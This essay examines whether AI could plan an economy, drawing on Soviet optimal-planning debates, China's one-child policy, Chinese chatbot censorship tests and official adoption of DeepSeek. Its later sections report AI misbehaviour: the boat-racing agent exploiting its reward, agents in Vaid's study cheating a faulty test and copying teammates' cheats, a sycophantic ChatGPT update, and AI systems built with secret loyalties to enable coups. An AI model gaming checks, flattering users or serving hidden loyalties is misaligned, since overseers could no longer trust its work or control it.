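AI can already find commercially useful information that is missing from ordinary tables. In a study of toy cars on Amazon, described in slides by Spindler (2026), AI models turned product descriptions and pictures into numbers and used them to predict prices and sales. The predictions were much better than those from standard product data because the models picked up qualities like branding and visual appeal.

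This supports Sandbu's view that software can detect preferences nobody has written down. But the models learned from prices sellers had set and purchases customers had made. Pirrong argues that if AI allocates goods itself, those transactions "will never occur", and the AI will lose the information it had been using.

Mises's objection is strongest for a system that abolished all buying and selling. If the state kept shops, an AI planner would still have data about shoppers. But enterprises would not sell each other machines, materials or whole factories, and those sales were his main concern.

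Pirrong is less convincing when he says that AI is limited by the historical data it was trained on and cannot keep up with events. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that current models can search databases and call other programs while they work. A system connected to a factory's sensors could detect a broken machine within seconds.

New products are different, because some of the knowledge about them does not exist until somebody makes and sells them. *AI and the upside-down world* (2026), by the Dutch pension manager APG, gives the iPhone as an example. Consumers were not asking for one in 2006, and Apple found out how many people wanted it only after taking the risk. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2026 that Thinking Machines, an AI company, had made a similar argument in Hayek's terms. In the passage that the economics blogger DBx (2026) quotes, the company describes productive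 knowledge as "tacit, local, fleeting, and held privately", and says that central planning did not fail for lack of intelligence.

Frey supports this with economic history. Central direction worked well when countries were catching up with known technology. The Soviet Union grew quickly at first, and French planners coordinated investment successfully while progress was predictable. By 1980 Japan's closely coordinated car industry was 17 per cent more productive per worker than its American competitors. But Soviet and French planners coped badly with the uncertainty of the computer revolution, and Japan fell behind when the advantage moved from hardware to software. These countries differed in many other ways, and France and Japan had market economies, so the pattern is only suggestive.

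Frey's argument about AI itself has held up less well. He wrote in 2025 that language models "default to statistical consensus" and that one trained in 1633 would have insisted the Sun went round the Earth. AI systems have since solved mathematical problems that researchers had failed to solve for decades, which they could not have done by repeating the consensus. But mathematicians can check a proof by reading it, and there is no similar way to check whether people will want a new kind of telephone.

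AI could still help planners with new products by proposing thousands of designs and testing many of them in simulation, but somebody would have to decide which ones to build and when to abandon a failure. According to APG, millions of investors, companies and customers now make these decisions independently and learn from profits and losses when they were wrong. Even Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect local decisions to keep an advantage in periods of innovation and turbulence.

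No government has yet let AI allocate machines and investment across an economy without market prices, so neither Sandbu's largest claim nor his critics' claim that this could never work has been tested. The Soviet record counts against planning new technology from the centre, but Soviet planners had no tools that could invent a product or simulate its use. A useful trial would give an AI planner a budget for new products in one industry where private firms also compete, then compare what customers bought from each.

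## Who chooses the goals when an authoritarian state directs AI?

Kantorovich's method could find the best plan only after somebody had defined "best", and an AI planner would need a definition too. In the second half of the 1960s, economists at CEMI, the Moscow institute for computerised planning, tried to write one for the whole Soviet economy. This started a dispute that no computer could have settled, about who had the right to decide what the economy should aim for.

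### The quarrel over the Soviet objective

CEMI called its theory the System for the Optimal Functioning of the Economy, or SOFE. Under director Nikolai Fedorenko, its economists treated the economy as a hierarchy with one objective function at the top. Planners would calculate the plan that best served this objective, and the calculation would also produce shadow prices. An enterprise that sought the highest profit at those prices would serve the national objective without detailed orders. In *Mathematical Economics in the Soviet Union* (1986), Katsenelinboigen, who had helped develop the theory, regards this link between the national goal and the enterprise's profit as its main contribution.

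The economists disagreed about the objective. Ericson, in *The Growth and Marcescence of SOFE* (2018), lists three candidates. Kantorovich and Katsenelinboigen let political leaders set the targets, then calculated the cheapest way to meet them or the largest output in the proportions the leaders wanted. Nemchinov preferred "rational" norms of consumption that scientists would work out. Volkonskii wanted to base the objective on what buyers actually demanded.

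Suppose a mill has enough steel for either a gas pipeline or a large batch of bicycles. If the Politburo has set the length of pipeline it wants, the mill makes the pipe. If scientists have decided that every child needs a bicycle, some of the steel goes to bicycles. If buyers' demand decides, the steel goes to whoever values it more. The same computer could do all three calculations with the same figures for steel, so choosing a calculation meant choosing whether politicians, experts or shoppers set the goals.

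In *Communist Planning versus Rationality* (2022), the historian of economics János Mátyás Kovács counts the choice of goals among the questions the optimisers never settled. He quotes another historian, Adam Leeds, who called the objective function "nothing other than a name for the economic sovereign". In the same book, Andrei Belykh doubts that a society whose groups want different things has a single optimum at all. If it has none, there is no authoritative set of shadow prices either.

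Fedorenko could avoid the difficulty by speaking generally. In *On the Elaboration of a System of Optimal Functioning* (1973) he called for optimal decisions in every enterprise, ministry and department of Gosplan. No minister needed to object as long as nobody specified what the decisions should optimise. Kovács adds that a serious discussion of values would have raised questions the censors would not have welcomed, such as how much welfare to give up for weapons.

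### Shadow prices and Marx

Orthodox economists attacked the prices as well as the objective. Marx traced the value of a good to the labour that society needs to make it, but a field or a machine can have a shadow price simply because it is scarce. Soviet economists also linked reasoning about one more unit of a good to Western theories of "marginal utility". In 1943 a professor of statistics had dismissed Kantorovich's work by saying that the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, "Mussolini's favorite", also wrote about the optimum.

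Boldyrev and Düppe, in *Programming the USSR* (2020), describe how Kantorovich tried to reconcile his work with Marxist economics. He argued that Marx's "socially necessary" labour was a norm, and that only a planned economy could calculate it. A leading journal rejected his paper on the subject in 1945. When he submitted a new version to another journal in 1957, somebody destroyed the proofs at least twice before an abridged text appeared. At a conference in 1960, the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov defended him, saying that all problems of this type led to similar formulas, whatever the politics of the person solving them.

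Viktor Novozhilov, an economist who took a similar approach, chose a more Marxist objective of using as little labour as possible. But his model took the quantities of final goods as given. It could show how to make 1,000 bicycles with the least work, but not whether the country should make bicycles. Katsenelinboigen calls such models "Marxoidian" and thinks that making them look orthodox had serious drawbacks. They also counted skilled and unskilled work in the same units, which hid the reason for paying skilled workers more.

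Doctrine probably mattered less than the critics' language suggests. Ananyin and Melnik (2025) point out that shadow prices were neither Marxian values nor prices based on private tastes, because they came from an objective that somebody outside the model had supplied. By 1968, Nikolai Tsagolov, a prominent Marxist economist at Moscow University, had accepted the use of marginal costs in planning. Katsenelinboigen believed that Soviet leaders could find a sentence in Marx or Lenin to support almost anything, and in 1965 they gave Kantorovich, Novozhilov and Nemchinov the Lenin Prize. The political economists had more to lose, because Kantorovich was entering a field in which they had been the official authorities.

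Gosplan's objection was more practical. Its officials regarded CEMI's optimal plans as forecasts at best, because to them a real plan was an order. Ericson concludes that practical planners never accepted SOFE, although some of its ideas appeared in local experiments and later in Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms.

### Why rulers keep their priorities loose

In theory, a dictatorship should have found the problem easier than a democracy. Kenneth Arrow, who later served on the American panel that judged Soviet cybernetics, proved in 1951 that no voting rule can always combine people's rankings of three or more options into one consistent ranking while meeting a few reasonable conditions. One condition is that no single person dictates the result, and the only rule that meets all the others is to copy one person's ranking.

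Majority voting can fail to produce a consistent ranking of goals, even in a committee of three. One member ranks tanks above housing and housing above schools. Another ranks housing first, then schools, then tanks, and the third ranks schools first, then tanks, then housing. A majority then prefers tanks to housing, housing to schools, and schools to tanks. A Politburo that voted would have had the same problem as a parliament. A single ruler could avoid it, but only by having a complete and stable ranking for a system to copy.

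The archives suggest that even Stalin did not have a complete set of goals for the economy. In *The Dictator's Orders*, the economic historian Paul Gregory found that the Politburo routinely set only a few targets and left the rest to Gosplan and the ministries. In January 1930 the Central Committee's whole staff was 375 people, less than half the size of Gosplan's. The leaders also spent time on details, such as which factory should get three cars.

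The few targets that Soviet leaders set could change when somebody argued with them. In December 1947 Stalin wanted to cut the investment plan from 60 billion roubles to 40 billion because he feared that too much money would push up prices. Nikolai Voznesensky, the head of Gosplan, persuaded him to allow 50 billion, and Stalin's final signed order was for 55 billion. Stalin praised Voznesensky for disagreeing openly, while other colleagues hid their disputes and tried to make him "a rubber stamp". Voznesensky's rivals later turned on him, and he was executed. An official who learned from this would have been careful about asking the leader to rank his goals.

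Gregory also describes a lasting difference between Gosplan and the Politburo over vehicle supply. Gosplan wanted gradual changes and, in a shortage, fairly equal cuts. The Politburo valued its power to move resources at short notice, and it reshuffled them radically when supplies fell short. According to *Foundations of Soviet Strategy for Economic Growth*, Soviet writers on planning had by then dropped the idea of consistency and stressed the planner's "maneuverability" instead.

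A stated objective would have reduced that freedom. If the Politburo had decided that one tank was worth forty tractors, the agriculture minister could have cited the figure whenever the army took the steel. Rindzevičiūtė argues in *The Unlikely Revolutionaries* (2019) that some Soviet specialists in decision-making saw their methods as a way to limit the personal power of Party leaders. That limit also gave leaders a reason to dislike the methods.

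A precise goal also lets other people see when the ruler has missed it. In the 1970s Soviet forecasters calculated that output per person would still not exceed the American level by the 1990s. Katsenelinboigen connects findings like this with the lack of a new fifteen- or twenty-year plan, which the country needed. The programme for 1961–80 had promised communism, and Soviet leaders would have had to explain the delay in any new plan.

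Stalin's habits are imperfect evidence about the Brezhnev years, when power was less personal. But a collective leadership also had Arrow's problem. Katsenelinboigen thought the leaders supported mathematical planning because it promised a better economy without taking away their power to appoint people, as market reform would have done. They funded the institutes and the computers but kept the choice of goals to themselves.

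### Song Jian and the one-child policy

Song Jian, a specialist in missile guidance, helped China's leaders choose a precise numerical goal, which they adopted in 1980. He had taken a doctorate in Moscow and worked on cybernetics and missile control. According to Law & Liberty, he and his colleagues kept their protection and resources through the Cultural Revolution, when many other Chinese scientists suffered. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping, who was then becoming China's most powerful leader, asked the defence scientists to help with civilian problems. Song had recently read Western books warning of overpopulation, and he chose to work on that problem.

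His population model started from the number of people of each age. Everyone grew a year older at each step, and the model removed those who could be expected to die. It then added the births:

births in a year = *β* × the sum, over all ages, of (women of that age × the share of a woman's children born at that age)

Here *β* is the average number of children per woman over her lifetime. The other inputs were the death rate at each age and the usual timing of births. Song's model treated *β* like a missile's control signal, which an engineer adjusts until the predicted path reaches the target, except that the target was a population. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh told Marketplace (2010) that Song had "treated people like missiles".

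The group's projections, which Chinese newspapers printed in early 1980, ran for a hundred years:

| Children per woman | Projected population in 2080 |
|---|---|
| 3.0 | 4.3 billion |
| 2.3 | 2.1 billion |
| 2.0 | 1.5 billion |
| 1.5 | 0.8 billion |
| 1.0 | 0.4 billion |

The equation could not show which row was best, so Song chose by estimating how many people the country ought to have. Wikipedia Deep Dive's *One-child policy*, a popular retelling, gives his ideal as 700 million, well below the billion or so who already lived there. Only the two lowest rows come close to that target, which makes a strict limit on births look like a result of the calculation. A target of 1.2 billion would have pointed to something nearer two children. Song's target rested on contestable judgements about food and resources, but it reached the leaders together with the equations and seemed as precise as they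 were.

The inputs were weak as well. Greenhalgh told Marketplace that China had no reliable population data at the time. Liang Zhongtang, a critic of the plan, argued in key meetings that rural families would find a single child unthinkable. His objection was also technical, because Song's method treated *β* as something the state could set, even though families could hide a second child from officials.

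Greenhalgh has spent years explaining why the leaders trusted Song over people who knew more about families. Her *Science, Modernity, and the Making of China's One-Child Policy* (2003) traces the policy's core ideas to Western science, contrary to the common view that they came from communist ideology. Her article *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005) shows that Song, with the resources of defence science and the confidence they gave him, boldly altered the work of the Club of Rome, an international group that had used computer models to predict the exhaustion of the world's resources.

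Song also had a powerful patron in Qian Xuesen, who had been Mao Zedong's trusted science adviser, according to the *Science* review of Greenhalgh's book that appears in UC Irvine's *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010). After Mao's death the leaders wanted policies that looked factual and modern, and Song offered equations, computer output and foreign references. The publisher's summary of Greenhalgh's *Just One Child* says that a handful of aerospace engineers "hijacked" the making of population policy.

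That word may overstate the engineers' influence. Chen Yun, one of the most senior Party leaders, had already urged a rule of one child per couple in June 1979, and the birth rate had been falling steeply for a decade under earlier campaigns. Song's projections gave leaders who already wanted fewer births a reason to choose the strictest limit and a way to answer colleagues like Liang.

The goal was easier to adopt than SOFE's. It was one number, so nobody had to compare housing with tanks. Officials could count births in each village. No ministry lost control of its budget or its figures, and the burden fell on families, who had no organisation to defend them. The state enforced the policy with fines and, in many places, forced abortions and sterilisations. It allowed many rural couples a second child from the mid-1980s, but it did not end the general one-child rule until 2016. The population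 has been shrinking since 2022, and in 2025 the government began paying parents a yearly subsidy for each child under three.

### Where the state wants AI used

Authoritarian governments direct AI today by promoting its use in chosen fields, limiting what models may say, and influencing what developers train systems to pursue. A government can be strong in one of these powers and weak in another.

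China's main programme for promoting the use of AI is "AI Plus". In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, told officials to spread AI through science, industry, consumer goods, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It wanted AI agents and smart devices to reach a "penetration rate" above 70 per cent in these areas by 2027 and above 90 per cent by 2030. That October the Party adopted recommendations for the 2026–30 plan that again put AI Plus among national priorities and called for extraordinary measures to master core technologies such as chips.

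These targets are for adoption, so an official can report that 90 per cent of hospitals use an AI agent without knowing whether it helps patients, just as Soviet officials could count management systems that did little. The hospital, the software company and the local health bureau still have to decide what the agent should do when a shorter queue would mean a more hurried diagnosis.

Russia's strategy has similar targets, but the country has less computing power to meet them. Vladimir Putin approved the strategy in 2019 and revised it in February 2024. The revised text sets a target of 1 exaflop of computing power for AI by 2030, up from 0.073 in 2022. An exaflop is a quintillion calculations a second, roughly the speed of Frontier alone, although the two figures may not count calculations in the same way. The strategy also aims to raise the share of Russians who trust AI from 55 to 80 per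 cent. A government can raise the measured share by making AI more trustworthy, but also by advertising or changing the survey question.

In November 2023, Putin gave another reason for the revision. He complained that Western models often ignored or "cancelled" Russian culture and said that their dominance in Russia would be unacceptable. This goal concerns the content models produce, and China has gone much further than Russia in turning such a goal into rules.

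### What models may say

Chinese regulators have required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" since August 2023. Their Interim Measures for generative AI forbid content that incites people to subvert the state, overthrow the socialist system or damage national unity. A company whose service could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm.

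A standards committee turned these phrases into a test, published in February 2024. The committee listed 31 kinds of risk and told each company to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all of them. For the assessment, the company draws 1,000 of these questions at random, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a set it should answer, which includes questions about China's political system, history and heroes. The 5 per cent limit prevents a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses to discuss China.

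This is a much more exact instruction than SOFE received. The regulators could list examples and set a pass mark, so they did not have to define socialist values completely. Employees still have to judge whether an answer is acceptable, and a cautious company will probably read the rules more strictly than the regulator does.

Outside tests show that the rules, or the companies' expectation of them, change what models say. In January 2025 the software-testing company Promptfoo gave DeepSeek's R1 model 1,360 prompts about subjects sensitive in China, and the model refused about 85 per cent of them. Promptfoo chose its prompts to provoke refusals, so the figure doesn't measure how often the model refuses in ordinary use. The company also found that simple rewording avoided many of the refusals.

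*Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu, 2026) makes a better comparison by putting the same 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and American models. DeepSeek's model refused 36 per cent and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent, compared with under 3 per cent for OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama. The Chinese models' answers were also shorter and more often inaccurate. These models were more reticent in English too, which points to deliberate training or filtering, though a model could also pick up some bias by learning from censored Chinese websites.

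A misleading answer is harder to notice than a refusal. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models did. This figure needs more caution than a count of refusals, because the center belongs to a rival government and was judging which narratives were misleading.

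The rules constrain companies more than models, because anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer freely. Its staff had identified about 300 censored subjects and collected 40,000 prompts about them. DeepSeek and Baidu have released newer models since these tests, so the percentages describe 2025 better than the present.

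### What a system is trained to pursue

An AI agent that runs a power grid or a tax office for days at a time needs a goal as well as limits on what it says, such as a chatbot's avoidance of the subject of Tibet. Developers shape this goal partly through reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the system's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The system will exploit any gap between this score, called an objective function, and what the developers meant.

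In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for the points it scored by hitting targets along the course. It learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets as they reappeared. It crashed, caught fire and never finished the race, but it scored about 20 per cent more than human players. Soviet tube works had similarly made thick tubes because they earned credit by the ton. A more capable system finds gaps between the stated goal and the intended one faster, so a careless goal becomes more dangerous as the system improves.

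Training a model to change one behaviour can also change others. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious security flaws in 19 per cent of cases when the prompt had no political content, and in 27 per cent when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike found no sign that anyone had ordered this. Its researchers suggested that training the model to follow the Party's line had taught it to associate certain words with something bad. If so, a rule about speech also affected engineering work, which the regulators did not intend.

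The Chinese government does not publish the goals it wants such agents to have, but it does state a condition for all of them. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that, according to China's account of the November 2026 talks between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump in Shenzhen, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". This rule is worth having, but it does not specify which humans should be able to stop or correct a system. A ministry, a provincial Party secretary and the company that trained the system could all claim that control, and they might give the system opposite orders.

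Control of this kind could make a precise objective less necessary. In the 1960s and 1970s, planners in Siberia modelled regional industries without a single end goal and expected to rerun their models as conditions changed, according to an extract in P2P Foundation's *Economic Cybernetics for Socialism*. A ruler could likewise give an AI system one task at a time and correct the results.

Language models strengthen this argument because they can act on a vague instruction. Kantorovich's method needed an exact weight for every good. An official today could tell a model to keep the farmers supplied without leaving the factories short, and the model would fill in the rest from what it had learned about farms, factories and officials. CEMI's theorists were stopped because nobody would write the objective down, and that obstacle is now lower.

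But the model then supplies the missing weights, which come from its training data and the people who trained it. Stalin made a similar complaint about experts when he wrote to Vyacheslav Molotov that Gosplan's specialists were allocating the money while the Politburo turned into "a court of appeals". He told Molotov to hound them out of Moscow. A ruler who distrusts an AI system's judgement can have its developers retrain it, which changes every copy at once and is far easier than replacing thousands of officials. But the ruler would first have to notice the problem, and would then depend on the developers to fix it.

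A ruler can probably state a goal well enough for a capable system when the result is easy to check, as with a list of forbidden answers or an aircraft to intercept. For broad aims such as prosperity or stability, the system's makers would decide much of what the goal means. A clearly stated goal can also be wrong, as with China's one-child rule, which officials understood and carried out for thirty-five years.

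### What democracies and companies face

Democracies have no agreed objective function either, and rarely try to write one. Their advantage is that people harmed by a goal can get it changed. India's sterilisation campaign offers a comparison with China's population policy. During the Emergency of 1975–77, when Indira Gandhi suspended civil liberties and postponed elections, officials sterilised more than eight million people in a single year to meet quotas, often by force. Voters removed the government in March 1977, and the mass campaign ended. India had behaved much like an authoritarian state during the Emergency, so the elections mattered more than any better way of choosing the target.

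An AI company has to choose a measurable goal for how its model behaves in a conversation, even though companies, as Shalizi writes in *Planned Economies*, "are handed their objective function", profit. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT using training that gave weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to reward agreement, and the updated model flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew it within days, after users had posted examples widely online. By contrast, Liang Zhongtang objected to Song's plan in closed meetings before the policy began, and the state took more than three decades to act on his objection.

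## Will officials resist AI as they resisted OGAS?

Rulers need officials to carry out their goals. Soviet officials praised computers for two decades while rewriting every version of Glushkov's network that would have let others see their figures. Chinese officials also praise AI, but they began installing it within weeks of getting a strong domestic model. This speed looks like evidence against any comparison with OGAS, though much depends on which systems they installed.

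### What the Soviet record predicts

Soviet officials drew power from holding information and granting approval, and a shared network threatened both. Once the Party had endorsed computers, officials could not safely oppose the network in public, so they delayed it, divided it among agencies, or accepted the machines without the parts that exposed the officials themselves.

If the same mechanism is at work in an authoritarian state today, agencies are likely to hold on to data that the centre wants to combine, and to build rival platforms that do the same job. Offices are likely to install AI because their superiors count installations, and to report better results than users get. Officials are also likely to accept AI that helps with their work without reducing their authority, as Soviet directors accepted process control.

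China is the best place to check whether officials resist AI, because the central government wants to combine data and spread AI widely, and its own documents describe what has gone wrong. Those documents may be biased, since Beijing has an interest in blaming local officials for problems its own targets may have caused.

### Combining the data

In its 2022 guidelines for a national system of government data, the State Council's General Office admitted that agencies shared too little data and used different technical standards, and that supply did not match demand. The next year the government created the National Data Administration to take charge of data policy, and placed it under the National Development and Reform Commission, the successor to China's own state planning commission.

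Local data bodies multiplied at the same time. *China's National Data Group 国家数据集团* (Stokols, 2026) reports that all 31 provinces had one by May 2024, and that by mid-2025 at least 27 also had a state-owned company to handle the commercial side. Several cities opened exchanges where agencies and firms were supposed to trade data. The first opened in Guizhou, in the south-west, in 2015. One of its managers predicted 10 billion yuan of trade, but by 2019 it was handling about 5 million yuan a year. Shanghai's exchange handled 1.16 billion yuan in 2023, though Stokols still calls the volume of data on the exchanges "paltry".

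The duplication matches the prediction about rival platforms, although Beijing encouraged some of it as an experiment. Low activity on the exchanges is weaker evidence of hoarding, because companies can trade data without them. An executive at a Shanghai data firm told Stokols that two companies can simply sign a contract with each other. Companies also worry that using an exchange could give away trade secrets or attract regulators. None of this shows how often one ministry refuses to share data with another.

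A better clue comes from *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), which the Cyberspace Administration of China and the planning commission issued for government offices. The regulators told agencies to stop repeatedly requesting and collecting the same data. If offices shared their files, local staff would not have to keep supplying the same figures. This suggests that the problem of 2022 persisted three years later, but it doesn't show whether the cause was self-protection or incompatible software.

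Official reports are more positive. In People's Daily's *China sees accelerated growth in data value under three-year action plan* (2026), an official of the National Data Administration describes the plan as a success. Xinhua's *China establishes data-focused new central SOE to unlock data value* (2026) puts China's data output in 2025 at 52.26 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes), 27 per cent more than the year before. But that figure measures how much data people and machines produced, so an hour of footage from a warehouse camera counts even if nobody looks at it.

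On 20 October 2026 the state founded the China National Data Group, a company directly under the central government. Stokols regards it as an effort to consolidate the scattered exchanges and provincial groups. The three state telecom operators hold 15 per cent each and the two electricity grid companies 12.5 per cent each, so firms with some of the country's largest stores of data own 70 per cent of a company meant to put data to use. These stakes may make the firms more willing to cooperate, or may let them limit what the company does. The company is only a few weeks old, so there is no record to judge it by.

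### The rush to install DeepSeek

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. By mid-February, at least eight cities had announced that they were using its models in local government, according to China Services Info. Sixth Tone's *As DeepSeek Expands, China's Cities Roll Out 'AI Public Servants'* describes similar adoption from Hohhot in Inner Mongolia to Guangzhou in the south. Most of these "AI public servants" were programs that drafted paperwork or handled residents' requests, not officials with the power to make decisions.

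The Star's *Local officials in China told to use DeepSeek AI* (2025) reports that authorities in a few places encouraged officials to use DeepSeek in making decisions, the first time officials had been urged to use a specific model for this. The Party newspaper in Foshan, near Guangzhou, said the model could support the city government's decisions. China's leaders also encouraged local governments to speed up the use of AI in critical infrastructure, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes, and the Jamestown Foundation describes a signal at the country's main annual political meeting that DeepSeek should spread nationwide.

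An office that adopted a model within a month of its release had little time to find out whether it helped. Wang (2025), in *AI 'employees' help streamline city services*, described local governments as "rushing" and the public as having mixed feelings. A supplier told China Daily (2025) that installing such a model could cost millions of yuan, and that the model would not take in new data without further engineering. The supplier was promoting its own solution, but if its claim was right, an office that skipped the engineering would have had a chatbot with no information about current cases.

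A list from the port city of Xiamen shows what officials wanted AI for. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated it, counts more than 100 proposed uses, each with contact details, presumably so that AI companies could offer to do the work. Most involve finding patterns and mistakes in large amounts of data, such as missing items in paperwork, or helping teachers mark assignments. Some, mainly from district governments, are for surveillance of residents. Checking forms takes no authority from the official who approves them, and the surveillance is aimed at residents rather than officials. The Soviet mechanism would therefore lead us to expect this enthusiasm, which is poor evidence that the same officials would accept a system that inspected them.

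Some of the adoption worked, at least by the cities' own figures. One city government said that AI had cut the average wait on its public hotline by 43 per cent and that 97 per cent of calls now went to the right place. Shenzhen Government Online reports that AI helpers cut staff time spent reviewing documents by 90 per cent and raised the accuracy of handling public requests from 70 to 95 per cent. The fall in hotline waits is more convincing than Shenzhen's figures, because waiting time is easy to measure and callers would notice if it had not fallen. Shenzhen also reports 95 per cent "format accuracy", which measures little more than whether documents had the right layout.

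The national guidelines of October 2025 list 13 uses of AI, and two of them would expose officials to scrutiny. One system records case data while law enforcement officers are working and looks up similar cases, so a superior could compare an officer's decision with what others had done. The other uses public feedback and economic indicators to assess whether a policy has met its objectives. If the Soviet record is a good guide, offices will be quick to install AI for drafting documents and slow to install these two. Counting installations by type, rather than in total, would be a better test of this.

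### The campaign against digital formalism

The Chinese Communist Party uses the word "formalism" for going through the motions to satisfy superiors, including by running systems that exist for show. In December 2023 its Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission issued rules against "formalism at the fingertips", covering government apps, official social media accounts and the chat groups in which superiors send instructions to local staff. The commission called such formalism one of the main burdens on local officials. It gave agencies one to two years to set up procedures for approving, evaluating and closing these systems, and three to five years to stop the problem from returning or taking a less visible form.

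Those rules came more than a year before the DeepSeek rush, so AI did not create the habit, but the regulators expected it to continue with AI. In the 2025 guidelines they told agencies to avoid chasing new concepts, building the same thing twice, building systems without maintaining them, and forcing staff to use tools that did not help. In December 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank, listed several other recent orders with the same aim, including one against "face projects" in public services.

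Beijing has prohibited installing AI for show three times in two years. Governments do not usually repeat a prohibition that often unless people are ignoring it, so the campaign is good evidence that the practice is common, though no one has published figures for how common. Beijing is partly at fault, because its target of 90 per cent adoption by 2030 rewards installation for show.

The guidelines would only partly reduce duplication. Under them, county governments should in principle use the computing power and models of the government above them instead of building their own. Each province should set up a single platform and keep one ledger of its models, data and computing power, to prevent "model silos". Central departments with enough resources may also run their own systems. This could reduce thousands of possible platforms to a few dozen, but each province and large department would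 still have its own, much as Gosplan's counterproposal left each Soviet ministry with a separate computer system. The regulators ask central departments to coordinate with the provinces but put no one in charge of settling disagreements.

### Doing without the officials

The comparison with OGAS has a serious weakness. Glushkov needed his opponents' help because a computer of the 1970s could not do a ministry's work if the ministry refused to cooperate, whereas AI agents might be able to.

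Suppose a provincial office must approve every factory extension. An official reads the application, checks the land records, asks the environment bureau for its opinion and signs. The official can stop a project that the leadership wants, or wait for a bribe, by leaving the file in a drawer. An AI agent could carry out all four steps in minutes and leave a record that Beijing could read. The official could then no longer block a project by delaying, because its approval would not depend on the official.

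Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states serve people's interests partly because they need people as taxpayers, soldiers, and officials who use their own judgement in applying the law. Even totalitarian states need people to staff their security services. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them, and a state that lived on taxes from AI companies could become even less responsive. This would happen gradually, as each office replaced a few people for sensible reasons and citizens lost the influence that came with being needed.

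Kulveit and colleagues list several reasons for states to replace officials with AI, and one bears directly on Soviet experience. AI systems, if the state can control them, do not form "independent power bases" or take bribes. The Soviet ministries were independent power bases, and they defeated OGAS. A ruler would find it attractive to replace such officials with AI, but everyone else would lose one of the few limits on the ruler's power.

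Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider a faster route in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who has seized power in the past has needed many people to cooperate. In August 1991 a group of Soviet leaders tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev but failed within three days, partly because officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building. Davidson and colleagues see three ways AI could remove the protection that such refusals provide. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to that leader. Someone who helps build an AI system could give it a secret loyalty. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI much stronger than anyone else's and use it to plan, persuade or attack computer networks.

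Loyal AI systems would solve the problem that Soviet leaders had with their ministries, but a ruler would face a new danger if the systems were secretly loyal to someone else. The company or security service that trained them could become a more dangerous rival than any finance minister. Davidson and colleagues recommend testing AI systems for hidden loyalties and giving several parties access to the strongest ones. A dictator would probably want the tests but refuse to share access.

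Both papers describe what could happen once AI is doing the officials' work. The Soviet case is more informative about the stage before that, when somebody has to approve the replacement and the officials can still veto it. In the example of the factory extensions, the office would first have to open its files, explain its unwritten rules, and give the agent authority to decide. Officials could delay any of those steps for years.

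Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to overcome this kind of resistance, because states that keep relying on people will fall behind states that do not. Competition from ARPANET revived OGAS but did not protect it from a finance minister's opposition. However, AI could offer larger and more visible gains than OGAS did, and a leader with more personal authority than Brezhnev could introduce it first in offices that have no powerful patron. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. If officials interrupt the spread of AI through government, disempowerment slows there, even if the models keep improving.

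### Agents as subordinates

AI agents would offer the advantage that Kulveit and colleagues describe only "if successfully controlled". A ruler who replaced officials with AI agents would escape the officials' private interests, but the agents might still not do what the ruler wanted.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how cheating spreads among AI agents, using 17 experiments and about 20,000 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems, but one of the tests that checked their work was faulty and failed correct code. An agent could pass only by writing code to satisfy the faulty test, which its instructions forbade. The honest choices were to fail or to report the fault. The Soviet oil enterprises were in a similar position when their ministry gave them targets that none could meet.

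When agents in the main model worked alone, 7 per cent of them cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of what each member had submitted and whether the check had accepted it. A third cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty, and Vaid traced this to one added sentence telling them that work passing the tests would be accepted. Once agents could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who had seen only honest work.

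Vaid added an AI reviewer that read the code and caught all but one of 172 cheats, but cheating still spread. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 went on to cheat. They had learned from it a method that worked on the faulty test. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

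The results do not show that AI agents are worse than officials, because every experiment used programming problems and most began with a cheat that Vaid had planted. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Warnings from honest agents also worked well if they came early. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents copied a cheater when nobody objected, 12 did so after one warning, and 2 did so after a second. A Soviet director's warning to the ministry that a target was impossible usually had no such effect.

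AI agents are also easier to replace than officials. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted were more than twice as likely to cheat on a new problem as agents that had not, but the difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's written notes. A ruler could restart the agents in a corrupted department every morning. But thousands of copies of one model share the same weaknesses, whereas Soviet directors varied, and some were honest.

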